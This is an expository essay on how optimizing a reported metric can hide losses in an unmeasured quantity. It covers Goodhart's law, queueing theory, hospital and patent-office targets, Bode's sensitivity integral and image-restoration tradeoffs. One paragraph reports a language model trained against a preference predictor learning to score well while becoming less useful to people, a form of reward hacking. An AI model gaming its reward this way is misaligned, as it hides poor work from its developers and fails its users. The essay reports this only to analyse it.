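# Optimizing a reported metric that is traded off against an unmeasured quantity

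## How a better number can hide a loss

People who run complex systems manage them using a few numbers. Hospitals use waiting times, software companies use response times, and AI developers use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Optimizing such a number means changing the system until the number improves, which is usually the reason for tracking it. But in some systems, past a certain point, the number can improve only if something else people value gets worse. If nobody measures that other thing, the figures don't show the loss. Economists, operations researchers, students of public administration and computer scientists have all described parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

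### A reviewer with a fixed working day

In an invented example, a reviewer has 480 minutes a day to check files for errors. The employer judges the reviewer by the number of files closed. Nobody reopens a closed file, so nobody knows what share of the errors the reviewer catches.

The number of files closed is the *reported metric*: the number that people publish, reward or use to choose between versions of a system. The share of errors caught is the *coupled quantity*, something people value that the system's structure ties to the reported metric and that nobody is measuring. The tie here is plain arithmetic. Each extra file leaves fewer minutes for the others, and a hurried reviewer misses more. Suppose that every file contains one error and that a reviewer who wastes no time can do this well and no better:

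| Files closed per day | Minutes per file | Share of errors caught | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 90% | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 34 | 86% | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 30 | 80% | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 24 | 65% | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 20 | 45% | 10.8 | 13.2 |

These rows lie on the *frontier*, the set of attainable pairs where neither quantity can improve unless the other gets worse. The *operating point* is the pair the reviewer actually achieves, and it may fall short of the frontier. For example, a reviewer who loses two hours a day looking for missing documents has only 30 minutes for each of 12 files, and catches 80% of the errors when 90% was possible. This shortfall is called *slack*, and it leaves room for both quantities to improve.

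The *exchange rate* is how much of the coupled quantity the system loses per unit gained on the reported metric, at a given operating point. Going from 12 files to 14 lowers the catch rate by two percentage points per extra file, and going from 20 to 24 lowers it by five points per extra file. In both cases, the employer sees only the extra closed files. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training, selection or management pushes the reported metric. In this example, the pressure might come from a bonus. A small bonus may only remove the slack, while a large one can move the reviewer far down the table.

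Even an employer who worries about quality can pick the wrong check. Someone who counted the errors caught each day would find 12.8 at 16 files and 13.0 at 20, and might conclude that standards had held, even though the number of errors missed had more than doubled.

### Three histories behind the same report

Now suppose that the quarterly figures show a rise from 12 files a day to 14. At least three different things may have happened.

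The employer may have put all the documents in one place, which gave the reviewer back the two lost hours. Each of the fourteen files then gets 34 minutes, and the catch rate rises from 80% to 86%. Both quantities improve because there was slack in the reviewer's day.

Or the reviewer had no wasted time to cut and just worked faster, and the catch rate fell from 90% to 86%. This is *movement along the frontier*, which trades a loss in one quantity for a gain in the other.

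In another case, the employer recovered one of the two lost hours, and the reviewer spent all of it on extra files at the old pace of 30 minutes each. The catch rate stayed at 80%. This is *neglect* rather than a trade. The coupled quantity stays flat because nobody works on it.

An audit at the end of the quarter would not sort these out. It would find 86% in the first two histories, one of which is a success and the other a loss. It would find its worst result, 80%, in the history where the catch rate never fell. Only someone who knew the catch rate at the start could tell them apart. (There is also a fourth possibility, a *shift of the frontier*: a tool that flags mismatched dates might let the reviewer close 14 files and still catch 90%.)

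Operations researchers have used this picture since at least 1998, when Schmenner and Swink introduced the theory of performance frontiers. As Piot-Lepetit (2024) explains in *Data-driven insights into the strategic operations of social enterprises*, the theory distinguishes the asset frontier, which is the limit set by a plant's equipment and technology, from the operating frontier, which is the tighter limit set by its management policies. Firms far from the asset frontier can often improve on several dimensions at once, while firms close to it face trade-offs. Piot-Lepetit found the same pattern among microfinance institutions, which lend to poor clients while trying to stay solvent. The distinction also shows that what counts as slack depends partly on what a person can change. The missing documents are a hard limit for a reviewer who cannot reorganize the files, but slack for an employer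 who can.

American patent examiners are a close real counterpart to the reviewer. The Patent Office gives them fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest. An examiner who finds no grounds for rejection must grant the patent, so a thin search favors the applicant. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through 1.4 million applications. As their hours roughly halved, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer rejections for obviousness (the most laborious kind) and granted 9 to 19 percentage points more of their applications, depending on the statistical model.

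Promotion changes more than examiners' hours, and at the top grades they also gain the authority to sign off their own work. But grant rates had already risen at an earlier promotion that didn't change supervision. The evidence that the extra patents were bad is weaker. It relies on the assumption that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly, and on the finding that owners renewed these patents less often and later patents cited them less. Still, the study is good evidence that these examiners had no slack left, because examiners with slack could have absorbed the cut in hours without granting more patents.

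The evidence from English hospitals is much less clear. From the early 2000s, the government published hospital ratings and threatened the jobs of managers who missed its targets, including a four-hour limit on stays in emergency departments. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts and found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted from the four-hour target. But OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarizes a study by the health economist Graham Cookson, who found that waiting-time targets shortened waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmissions.

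*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated that the four-hour target for emergency departments in England cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, apparently in part to meet the target, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. The target measured neither deaths nor spending, and only deaths improved. Optimizing a metric can affect several unmeasured quantities, and researchers can rule out losses only in the ones they check.

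### Goodhart's law, and a metric that stays accurate

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern made it widely known, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) says the social scientist Donald Campbell had the idea first, having warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

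Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms by which a proxy (the measure in use) can come apart from the goal it stands for:

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so the highest scores overstate the goal.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
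- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention itself breaks the link with the goal.
- Adversarial: another party with aims of its own exploits the fact that somebody is relying on the proxy.

The resulting harm varies greatly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the simplest model, in which the metric equals the goal plus an error. The harm is very small when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher metric goes with a lower value of the goal.

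Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a measure and its goal. In the reviewer's case, the count of files is exact both before and after the bonus. Nobody has cheated, and there is no noise to select for. The loss falls on something the count doesn't measure.

A reported number can be accurate and still hide a loss, which makes this problem different from falsified data. Bevan and Hood cite an inquiry that found evidence of falsification in a third of English ambulance trusts, which had "corrected" response times to meet the eight-minute target. They also describe a case from a parliamentary committee in which the number was accurate. An eye hospital met its target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. The hospital's own incident forms recorded that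 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, a figure Bevan and Hood think is too low. According to Hansard (2004), the record of British parliamentary debates, the committee's chairman apologized to the hospital's medical director because press coverage had inflated the number of victims from tens to thousands.

Software engineers can do the same thing without a targets regime or bad faith. Luu's *Goodhearting IQ, cholesterol, and tail latency* describes an application whose engineers tuned the delays within which 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of requests finish. All three delays met their goals. Between and beyond those points, delays were often nearly as bad as they could be, because the engineers had looked only at those three numbers.

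This is arguably a case of Goodhart's law, with the employer's true goal being some mixture of files closed and errors caught. While slack remains, better organization raises both, so files closed is a fair guide to the mixture. At the frontier it stops being one, which closely resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant. Identifying the frontier also shows why and where this change happens. The relationship between files closed and errors caught becomes stable and negative there, rather than collapsing into noise, and someone who knows how the work uses time can calculate it before the employer offers any bonus.

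### Why nobody notices

The simplest reason a loss goes unreported is that no one records it. In England, no body systematically checked what had been sacrificed for the reported successes, a gap Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". Evidence turned up mostly by accident, in inquiries into something else. They also point out that when the figures show a target was met, central government cannot tell whether the success was real, whether unmeasured work suffered for it, whether the target was met in a way that missed its purpose, or whether the data were manipulated.

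Machine learning has gaps in its audits too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a second model's predictions of which answers people will prefer. The language model may learn to score well with the predictor while becoming less useful to people. Developers do not run the full human evaluation during training, so the training curves look healthy throughout, and the decline shows up only in a review after deployment. This is a case of Goodhart's law proper, because the proxy itself is corrupted, but the missing measurements hide a trade-off just as well.

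Delay makes the loss even harder to notice. The count of files is available every evening, but a missed error may not surface for a year, if it ever does. Frakes and Wasserman had to wait four and eight years to see whether owners thought a patent was worth renewing. Manheim makes the same point about education, where the results that matter come so late that schools rely on grades and completion rates, which track those results poorly.

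The loss tends to fall on people outside the organization being measured. A patent examiner who grants an invalid patent does not pay for the lawsuit. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports a later estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in prosecution and litigation costs alone. The savings would go largely to applicants and litigants, while the Patent Office's own output figures would show only slower work. According to allegations that Bevan and Hood call strong, some English ambulance trusts met their response target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which left rural patients waiting longer.

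Such a loss does not appear in the reported figures, so anyone looking for it has to start from the structure of the system. The first step is to derive the trade-off, and the best-understood example comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The next steps are to identify the quantity that will get worse, predict which changes optimization will favor, and test whether a particular gain came from slack, from a better system or from the coupled quantity. Language models serve as the test cases, through their speed and running cost, their refusals of harmful requests, and their scores on question-answering and coding benchmarks. Once developers know the trade-offs, they can set a *floor*, a minimum level of the coupled quantity that a change must keep to be accepted, and decide how hard to optimize the metric.

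## Deriving a trade-off with queueing theory

A queue forms when work arrives at times nobody controls and each piece takes time to finish. Queueing theory gives formulas that relate waiting time to how busy the staff are and how quickly they work, both of which managers often try to increase. An analyst can use these formulas to calculate how much improving one quantity will worsen another before anyone changes the system.

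### Busy servers and long waits

A server is the person or machine that does the work. The *arrival rate*, λ, is the average number of jobs that arrive per hour. The *service rate*, μ, is the average number of jobs the server finishes per hour while busy, so the mean service time is 1/μ. *Utilization*, ρ, is the share of time the server is busy, which equals λ/μ. For example, a reviewer who receives five files an hour and can finish six is busy 83% of the time. If jobs arrive faster than the server can finish them, the backlog grows without limit, so the formulas apply only when ρ is below 1.

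The most general result is Little's law:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of jobs in the system, including those in the queue and the one in service, and W is the average time from a job's arrival to its completion. If an accountant charges one penny for every minute that each file spends in the office, and L files are present on average, the accountant collects an average of L pennies a minute. Each file also brings in W pennies on average, and λ files arrive per minute, so the same income is λW pennies a minute, which is why L = λW. The argument works for any number of servers and any order of service, as long as the averages converge to fixed values over time.

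Finding W itself requires more assumptions. In the simplest model, the M/M/1 queue, jobs arrive independently at random, and service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. The two Ms stand for "memoryless", because the time the server has already spent on a job doesn't help predict how much longer the job will take. The 1 means there is one server.

A new job finds L jobs ahead of it on average. Each of them needs another 1/μ on average, including the one in service, because its past gives no information about its future. The new job then needs its own 1/μ. So W = (L + 1)/μ, and replacing L with λW gives

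W = 1/(μ − λ) = (1/μ)/(1 − ρ)

With jobs that take 10 minutes on average, the results are:

| Utilization | Jobs finished per hour | Average jobs in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 4 | 50 minutes |
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 9 | 100 minutes |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 19 | 200 minutes |
| 0.99 | 5.94 | 99 | 1,000 minutes |

A manager who reports only utilization can present a rise from 95% to 99% as a modest success. The server finishes 4% more work, but the average job spends five times as long in the system. From the formula, this average time rises at a rate of (1/μ)/(1 − ρ)² per unit of utilization, which is 0.4 minutes per percentage point at 50% utilization, 10 minutes at 90% and 1,000 minutes at 99%.

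The tutorial *Queue Nonlinearity* recommends keeping utilization below 80–85% wherever short delays matter. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the curve of delay against utilization has no special bend there, and the best limit depends on how harmful a minute of delay is.

In *Latency Sneaks Up On You*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how software teams encounter this curve without noticing. Engineers make their code more efficient, which raises μ and greatly shortens the longest delays. Then traffic grows, or the company removes servers to save money, and the delays return even though the code is still just as fast. The efficiency work shifted the frontier, and the company later used the gain to run at higher utilization. Brooker adds that the disappointment sometimes leads companies to invest too little in efficiency.

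### Why variable jobs wait longer

M/M/1 fixes how much the jobs vary in length. In the early 1930s, Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin found a formula for one server and random arrivals that works for any distribution of service times:

Wq = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Wq is the average wait before service begins, S is the service time of a job, and E[S²] is the average of its square. Adding the mean service time to Wq gives W. The same formula can be written with the variability as a separate factor:

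Wq = (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2

C² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. It is 0 if every job takes equally long, and 1 for the exponential distribution, which gives the M/M/1 result again. With jobs averaging 10 minutes and 90% utilization, the average wait is 45 minutes if all jobs are equally long and 90 minutes if their lengths are exponentially distributed.

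Variability lengthens waits because long files take up a disproportionate share of the reviewer's time. Suppose that nine files in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55. The average is still 10 minutes, but the long files fill 55% of the reviewer's working time. If the reviewer is busy when a new file arrives, the file in progress is therefore probably a long one. On average, it needs another 16 minutes, which is more than an average file takes in total. At 90% utilization, the average wait is 146 minutes.

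An employer can shorten that wait without making anyone busier by finding out why some files take 55 minutes and fixing the cause. An easier way is for the reviewer to stop work on every long file after 25 minutes, which cuts the average wait from 146 minutes to about 10. Only the hard cases get less care. The other nine files in ten get the same care as before, so an inspector who looks at a few typical files will probably see no difference.

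### A faster reviewer who misses more

Besides stopping early, a reviewer can trade quality for speed by hurrying through every file. Suppose five short files arrive at random each hour, and the reviewer spends *s* minutes on the average file and catches a share 1 − exp(−s/5) of the errors. Each additional five minutes per file then catches about 63% of the remaining errors, so the first minutes catch the most.

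At 10 minutes per file, the service rate is six files an hour, and W = 1/(6 − 5), or one hour. At 8 minutes, the service rate is 7.5 files an hour, and W = 1/(7.5 − 5), or 24 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Minutes per file | Utilization | Average time in the system | Share of errors caught | Points lost per minute saved, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 60 minutes | 86.5% | – |
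| 8 | 67% | 24 minutes | 79.8% | 0.19 |
| 6 | 50% | 12 minutes | 69.9% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 33% | 6 minutes | 55.1% | 2.5 |

The reviewer finishes five files an hour in every row because five arrive each hour. A report on output and turnaround would show the same output, with turnaround time cut to a tenth. If each file contains one error, the number of missed errors in an eight-hour day rises from about 5 to 18.

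The early time savings add few errors because the queue is long. Going from 10 minutes per file to 8 saves 2 minutes of work and another 34 minutes of waiting. Going from 6 to 4 also saves 2 minutes of work, but only 4 minutes of waiting, because little waiting is left. Each minute cut from the work on a file also adds more errors than the one before. The exact exchange rate, (1 − ρ)² × exp(−s/5)/5, combines both effects. It gives the increase in the error rate per minute of total time saved, which rises from 0.075 percentage points at a pace of 10 minutes per file to 4.0 points at a pace of 4.

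An employer who knows the exchange rate can use it to choose a pace. One who is willing to give up half a percentage point of errors caught for each minute of turnaround should stop speeding up reviews just short of 8 minutes per file. An employer who rewards only turnaround has no reason to stop, because the time in the system keeps falling as *s* approaches zero, where the reviewer catches nothing.

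The table assumes that the reviewer spends all of the review time checking for errors. A reviewer who lost 2 of every 8 minutes looking for documents would also return files in 24 minutes, but would catch only 69.9% of the errors.

### Choosing a pace

In the example, files arrive at the same rate however well the reviewer works, but real customers may go elsewhere. *Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) models services whose value to the customer increases with the time the provider spends. Customers decide whether to join the queue based on quality, price and waiting time, and providers choose their speed with this in mind. Unlike in traditional models of competition on speed, adding competing providers makes each of them slower and more expensive. This is probably because the customers are divided among more providers, so each has a shorter queue and can spend longer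 on each person. A regulator who measured only speed and price would see a decline, even though customers were getting better service.

The right pace can also change with the length of the queue. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) studies a diagnostician who runs a series of imperfect tests while other people wait. After each test, the diagnostician updates the probability that the customer is of a given type, such as a patient who needs a hospital bed. The best policy is to keep testing while that probability lies within a certain interval and to decide once it leaves the interval. Under certain conditions, the interval should shrink as the queue grows. In a hypothetical case, a doctor might keep testing until 95% sure when the waiting room is empty, but stop at 80% when it is full. The diagnostician should sometimes even choose a diagnosis that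 goes against the test results. These results don't hold when nobody is waiting.

So lower accuracy at busy times isn't in itself evidence of carelessness, because the diagnostician is weighing the current patient's needs against those of the patients still waiting. Batt and Terwiesch (2012) likewise explain in *Doctors Under Load* that if both waiting and hurrying do harm, the best service time falls as the queue gets longer. The reviewer in the table could therefore do better than any of its rows by working slowly when the desk is clear and faster when files accumulate, since the table shows the frontier only for reviewers who keep a constant pace.

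People don't seem to manage this trade-off well. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) compares people's decisions in laboratory experiments with the optimal policy from a formal model. Participants decided when to stop gathering information about a case. More information could improve the diagnosis, but unattended cases accumulated while they gathered it.

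The participants reacted too little to the length of the queue. They stopped gathering information too early when the queue was short and gathering more would have added little congestion. When the queue was long, they gathered too much, and should have made more diagnoses without any test or while a test result was still pending. Over the whole experiment, they were less accurate than the optimal policy and had higher congestion costs.

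They could have improved both accuracy and speed by moving effort from busy periods to quiet ones, so they had slack even though nobody was idle and no documents were missing. This kind of slack is hard to find outside a laboratory, because an average service time can look reasonable even if every decision is mistimed.

### What emergency doctors do when the queue is long

Professionals treating patients may behave differently from laboratory participants. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, analyzed more than 350,000 adult visits to the emergency department of a large British teaching hospital, where doctors decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. They measured congestion by the number of other patients in the department relative to its estimated capacity at that hour. This excluded rushes that the hospital could have predicted and staffed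 for.

Patients waited less than 50 minutes on average to see a doctor in the quietest conditions and more than 95 in the busiest. Under the English four-hour target, this left an average of about 190 minutes before the limit in the quietest conditions and 145 in the busiest. Because the hospital paid £200 for each breach in any month when it missed the target, a longer wait meant less time with the doctor.

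The researchers counted an admission as avoidable if the patient left within 24 hours without any treatment or procedure, and a discharge as wrongful if the patient came back within seven days and doctors then admitted them. *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020), a revised version of the study with slightly stricter definitions, reports that avoidable admissions rose from 4.37% of patients in very quiet conditions to 5.56% in very busy ones, while wrongful discharges fell from 0.80% to 0.67%.

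Under pressure, the doctors made more mistakes overall but fewer wrongful discharges, the more dangerous kind. When they were unsure, they admitted the patient. One of them told the researchers, "No-one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to a hospital." A hospital that tracked only wrongful discharges would conclude that its doctors made better decisions when rushed. But patients who didn't need beds were occupying them just when beds were scarce. Under the M/M/1 formula, extra arrivals lengthen waits most when utilization is already high.

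The measure of avoidable admissions is imperfect because some of those patients did need a night of observation. Freeman and colleagues argue that the change in the rate is still informative, and they adjusted for differences between patients, including age, urgency and diagnosis. They also considered whether busy doctors admit patients to save time, but rejected the idea because an admission requires more paperwork than a discharge. However, admission also ends the time counted against the four-hour target, so some of the increase may be a response to the target rather than to uncertainty, as Gruber and colleagues suspected in their study of English hospitals.

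The hospital also reduced both kinds of mistake by sending about 10% of patients, mostly those with unclear symptoms, to a clinical decision unit, where senior staff could observe them for up to 24 hours. Freeman and colleagues estimated that without this unit, avoidable admissions would have risen from 4.34% to 4.96% and wrongful discharges from 0.71% to 0.92%. They estimated that even if the hospital had moved all the unit's staff and beds to the main department, avoidable admissions would still have risen to 4.77%.

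This looks like a shift of the frontier, because the same resources produced fewer mistakes by giving more time to the patients who needed it. The patients who stayed in the main department did slightly worse, since it was more crowded. The evidence is stronger for admissions than for discharges. In the raw data, patients from the unit were more likely to be wrongly discharged, because doctors had sent the hardest cases there. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction. When the researchers matched similar patients instead, the result for admissions held up, but the result for discharges was no longer statistically significant.

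### What the formulas leave out

W is a long-run average, and a very busy queue takes a long time to reach it. With 10-minute jobs, the effect of the starting conditions fades over about two hours at 50% utilization, 63 hours at 90%, and nine months of continuous work at 99%. A reviewer who starts each morning with an empty desk will therefore never reach the 1,000-minute average in the first table, and a short trial of a higher workload will understate its harm.

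The formulas also describe a single server. If the employer hires a second reviewer to share the queue, the average time becomes s/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the share of time each reviewer is busy. At 10 minutes per file, turnaround falls from 60 minutes to 12. One reviewer could match that only by spending 6 minutes per file, and would catch 69.9% of the errors instead of 86.5%. The employer has avoided the loss of quality by paying a second salary. Sharing a queue also makes high utilization less harmful: at 90%, 10-minute jobs spend 53 minutes in a system with two servers, compared with 100 minutes in a system with one. (Language-model servers need a different model again, because they process many requests at the same time.)

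The numbers in the reviewer's table also depend on tying the share of errors caught to the reviewer's average pace. If the share depended instead on the time spent on each file, and those times were exponentially distributed, the reviewer would catch 66.7%, 61.5%, 54.5% and 44.4% of errors in the four rows. These percentages are very different from the table's, but each minute saved still reduces the share of errors caught by more than the last.

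M/M/1 also assumes that the service rate doesn't depend on the length of the queue. Batt and Terwiesch tested this with more than 100,000 visits to an American emergency department. As the waiting room filled, the average treatment time rose from 3.2 hours to 3.9, then fell to 3.3. Crowding slowed individual tasks, and doctors took 26% longer to place their first order. But staff also found ways to speed up. Nurses at triage, the first assessment after arrival, ordered more tests so that results were ready sooner, averaging 0.9 per patient when the department was crowded and 0.3 when it was quiet.

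Ordering tests early shortens treatment without taking time away from the patient, so it may be a real improvement. But Batt and Terwiesch didn't measure the quality of care, and some of the early tests may have been unnecessary.

### When faster service is also better

The derivation assumes that quality rises with service time, which isn't always true. *Does haste always make waste?* (2018) proposes a category of "speed-intensive" services, in which customers mainly value a prompt response, so quantity and quality should rise together. Emergency medicine partly fits, since delay can harm patients. That may be why the four-hour target could reduce deaths in the study by Gruber and colleagues even while it put doctors under pressure.

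Hurrying can also create more work than it saves if mistakes have to be dealt with later. Freeman and colleagues note that patients whom doctors wrongly send home often return sicker and need more care than they would have the first time. In the reviewer's example, suppose that every missed error eventually takes the reviewer 15 minutes to repair. Each arriving file then creates s + 15 × exp(−s/5) minutes of work in total, which is 11.0 minutes at a pace of 8 minutes per file, 10.5 at a pace of 6, and 10.7 at a pace of 4. At 2 minutes per file, the total exceeds 12 minutes, the average gap between arrivals, and the backlog grows without limit.

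The total is lowest at about 5.5 minutes per file. A reviewer who works faster than that misses more errors and has more work to do, so slowing down would reduce both. The turnaround figures may not show this for some time, because the repair work arrives after the time is saved.

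## Finding the quantity that will pay

In the reviewer's case, both quantities were known from the start. An analyst usually has only the reported metric, and has to work out what the system ties to it before anyone has data on the other quantity. It helps to imagine the metric pushed to an extreme and ask what people would complain about. For each possible complaint, there are four questions to ask:

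- What budget do the two quantities share?
- Does one threshold set two error rates?
- Does a mathematical law fix their total, or otherwise limit the pair?
- Do the same underlying parameters drive both?

A quantity is a candidate if the answer to any of these questions is yes. The analyst then has to check that it is really linked to the metric, because two quantities can move in opposite directions for years without affecting each other.

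### Shared budgets and thresholds

The reviewer has limited time for both closing files and catching errors. The best way to test for this tradeoff is to change the time available and see whether the quality of the work changes. For example, the same patent examiners granted more applications as their hours fell. But if a reviewer with an idle hour closes two more files and misses more errors that month, the cause is probably something other than lack of time, such as a harder batch of files.

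Using one cutoff to decide every case links two error rates. A doctor who admits patients above a certain level of risk can lower that level and send fewer sick people home, but will also admit more people who don't need a bed. An analyst can confirm the link by applying several cutoffs to the same patients and counting both kinds of error. Comparing different patients can mislead, because in a winter with more serious illness, wrongful discharges may rise and avoidable admissions fall even if the doctor's cutoff stays the same.

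### Bode's integral

A feedback controller measures a system's error and corrects it. An autopilot, for example, holds an aircraft's nose at a set angle against slow and quick gusts. Engineers measure the controller's performance by the sensitivity, |S|, which is the size of the error with the controller divided by its size without it. The controller removes nine-tenths of the error at a frequency where |S| is 0.1, and doubles the error where |S| is 2. The error can grow because corrections arrive slightly late, and a quick disturbance may have reversed direction by then, so the correction adds to it.

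In symbols, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the combined response of the controller and the aircraft. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that if the aircraft is stable without its controller, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. The logarithm is negative where the controller helps and positive where it does harm, so the two areas must be equal. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) calls this the "waterbed effect", since pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another.

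Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. That gives an area of −ln 10, or about −2.3. If the controller can spread the offsetting amplification evenly over the next 10 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances there by 26%. If it has only the next 2 radians per second, it more than triples the disturbances in that range. A team that reported only how steady the aircraft was in slow gusts would report the same result in both cases.

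The result holds only if the system is linear, with one measured output and one control input, and the controller makes it stable. The loop's response must also fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) shows that if the response falls only as 1/ω, the integral for a stable system is negative, so the controller can reduce disturbances more than it amplifies them. In real loops the response usually falls faster than 1/ω, because motors and sensors add lags.

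If the aircraft would be unstable without its controller, the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions, so the total amplification must exceed the total reduction. Stein (2003) uses this formula to explain why a short stick is harder to balance on a hand than a long one. A short stick falls faster, which raises the integral, while a person can respond accurately only up to about two cycles per second.

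Stein also explains why a designer can't spread the amplification so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody would notice. The hardware would have to respond precisely at frequencies where its behavior is uncertain. Every real system has a limited *available bandwidth*, and nearly all the amplification has to fit inside it.

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows what the calculation can save. Its unstable motion grew at a rate of 6 per second, its controller had to perform well up to about 3 radians per second, and Stein put the available bandwidth at 40. With a simplified shape for the sensitivity curve, its peak is

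exp[(π × 6 + 3)/40] = 1.73

For a stable aircraft with the same bandwidth, the peak would be 1.08. Phase margin measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate. A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees, and the military required 45. Several teams designed controllers with advanced software and argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein later said a short calculation with Bode's integral at the start would have shown them that the aircraft would be marginal.

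In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) confirmed the general argument but found mistakes in how Stein had arrived at the bandwidth. Stein attributed the limit mainly to airframe vibrations at about 40 radians per second, but NASA's records put the first vibration at about 70. The formula also guarantees only a minimum margin, so the actual margin can be larger. Still, the phase margin was about 35 degrees in Grauer's detailed models of the X-29 at nine-tenths of the speed of sound.

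Bode's sensitivity integral fixes the total of log |S| across frequencies, but not the total harm from disturbances. A designer who knows that few disturbances occur at certain frequencies can put the amplification there and do little harm. Engineers can find where disturbances are amplified by measuring |S| across the whole available bandwidth. People usually infer a false tradeoff when they apply the integral where its conditions don't hold. For instance, an aircraft with a second sensor that detects gusts before they reach the wing can do better than the single-loop formula allows.

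### Accurate images and natural ones

Other mathematical laws rule out certain pairs of values without fixing a total. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves such a law for image restoration, where software tries to recover an original picture from a blurred, noisy or shrunken copy. Developers commonly score the software by *distortion*, the average difference between the restored picture and the original, usually measured by the squared error of each pixel.

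Suppose a pixel in a blurred scan of a black-and-white page is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). The guess with the lowest expected squared error is gray (0.5), with an error of 0.25. But the original page has no gray pixels, so anyone can tell that this one is fake. If the software picks black or white at random, the expected squared error doubles to 0.5. Across many such pixels, however, the output has the right mix of black and white, and a judge who sees one pixel at a time can only guess whether it is real.

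| Software's guess | Average squared error | How often the best judge can tell real from restored |
|---|---|---|
| Always gray | 0.25 | 100% |
| Gray half the time, otherwise random | 0.375 | 75% |
| Always random black or white | 0.5 | 50% |

The same thing happens with whole pictures. The restoration with the lowest squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged copy, and an average of many sharp pictures is blurry.

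Blau and Michaeli define perceptual quality by how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of natural ones. They write the frontier as

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the original, X̂ is the restored image, Δ is the distortion measure, D is the most distortion allowed on average, and d is a distance between the distributions of original and restored images. A lower P means more natural images. They prove that P never rises as D grows and that, if d is convex in its second argument (as most common choices are), P is a convex function of D. Each equal cut in distortion then reduces naturalness by at least as much as the one before.

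The first part of that theorem is true almost by definition, since a looser limit on distortion still permits everything the tighter one did. The conflict comes from another of their results, which applies when the damage has destroyed information and only one method of restoration minimizes the distortion. In that case, minimizing any distortion measure, even one designed to imitate human vision, can't be relied on to produce natural images. It might do so for one particular kind of image and damage, but an arbitrarily small change in either can change that. If the damaged copy still determined the original exactly, there would be no conflict.

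They also found that, for squared error, perfectly natural images never require more than twice the minimum error. The random guess in the example reaches this limit.

A test of 16 existing programs that enlarge images fourfold used six measures of distortion and an automatic measure of naturalness. No program combined low distortion with high naturalness, whichever distortion measure was used. Among programs far from that combination, lower distortion could go with more natural images, but among those close to it, lower distortion went with less natural ones. A developer who had checked the correlation while the software was still poor would have concluded that reducing pixel error would also make the images more natural.

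An empty corner on a chart may still be reachable. Until 2016, every program in this field had low distortion and unnatural output, so the region of natural-looking images was also empty, and developers later built programs that reached it. The evidence that part of the chart is out of reach comes from the theorem, although it doesn't give the exact boundary for real photographs. In a simpler test on noisy handwritten digits, Blau and Michaeli trained a network that matched the error of a standard method and produced far more natural digits. The standard method's poor images alone would have been weak evidence of a trade-off, because they could have been more natural without any increase in error.

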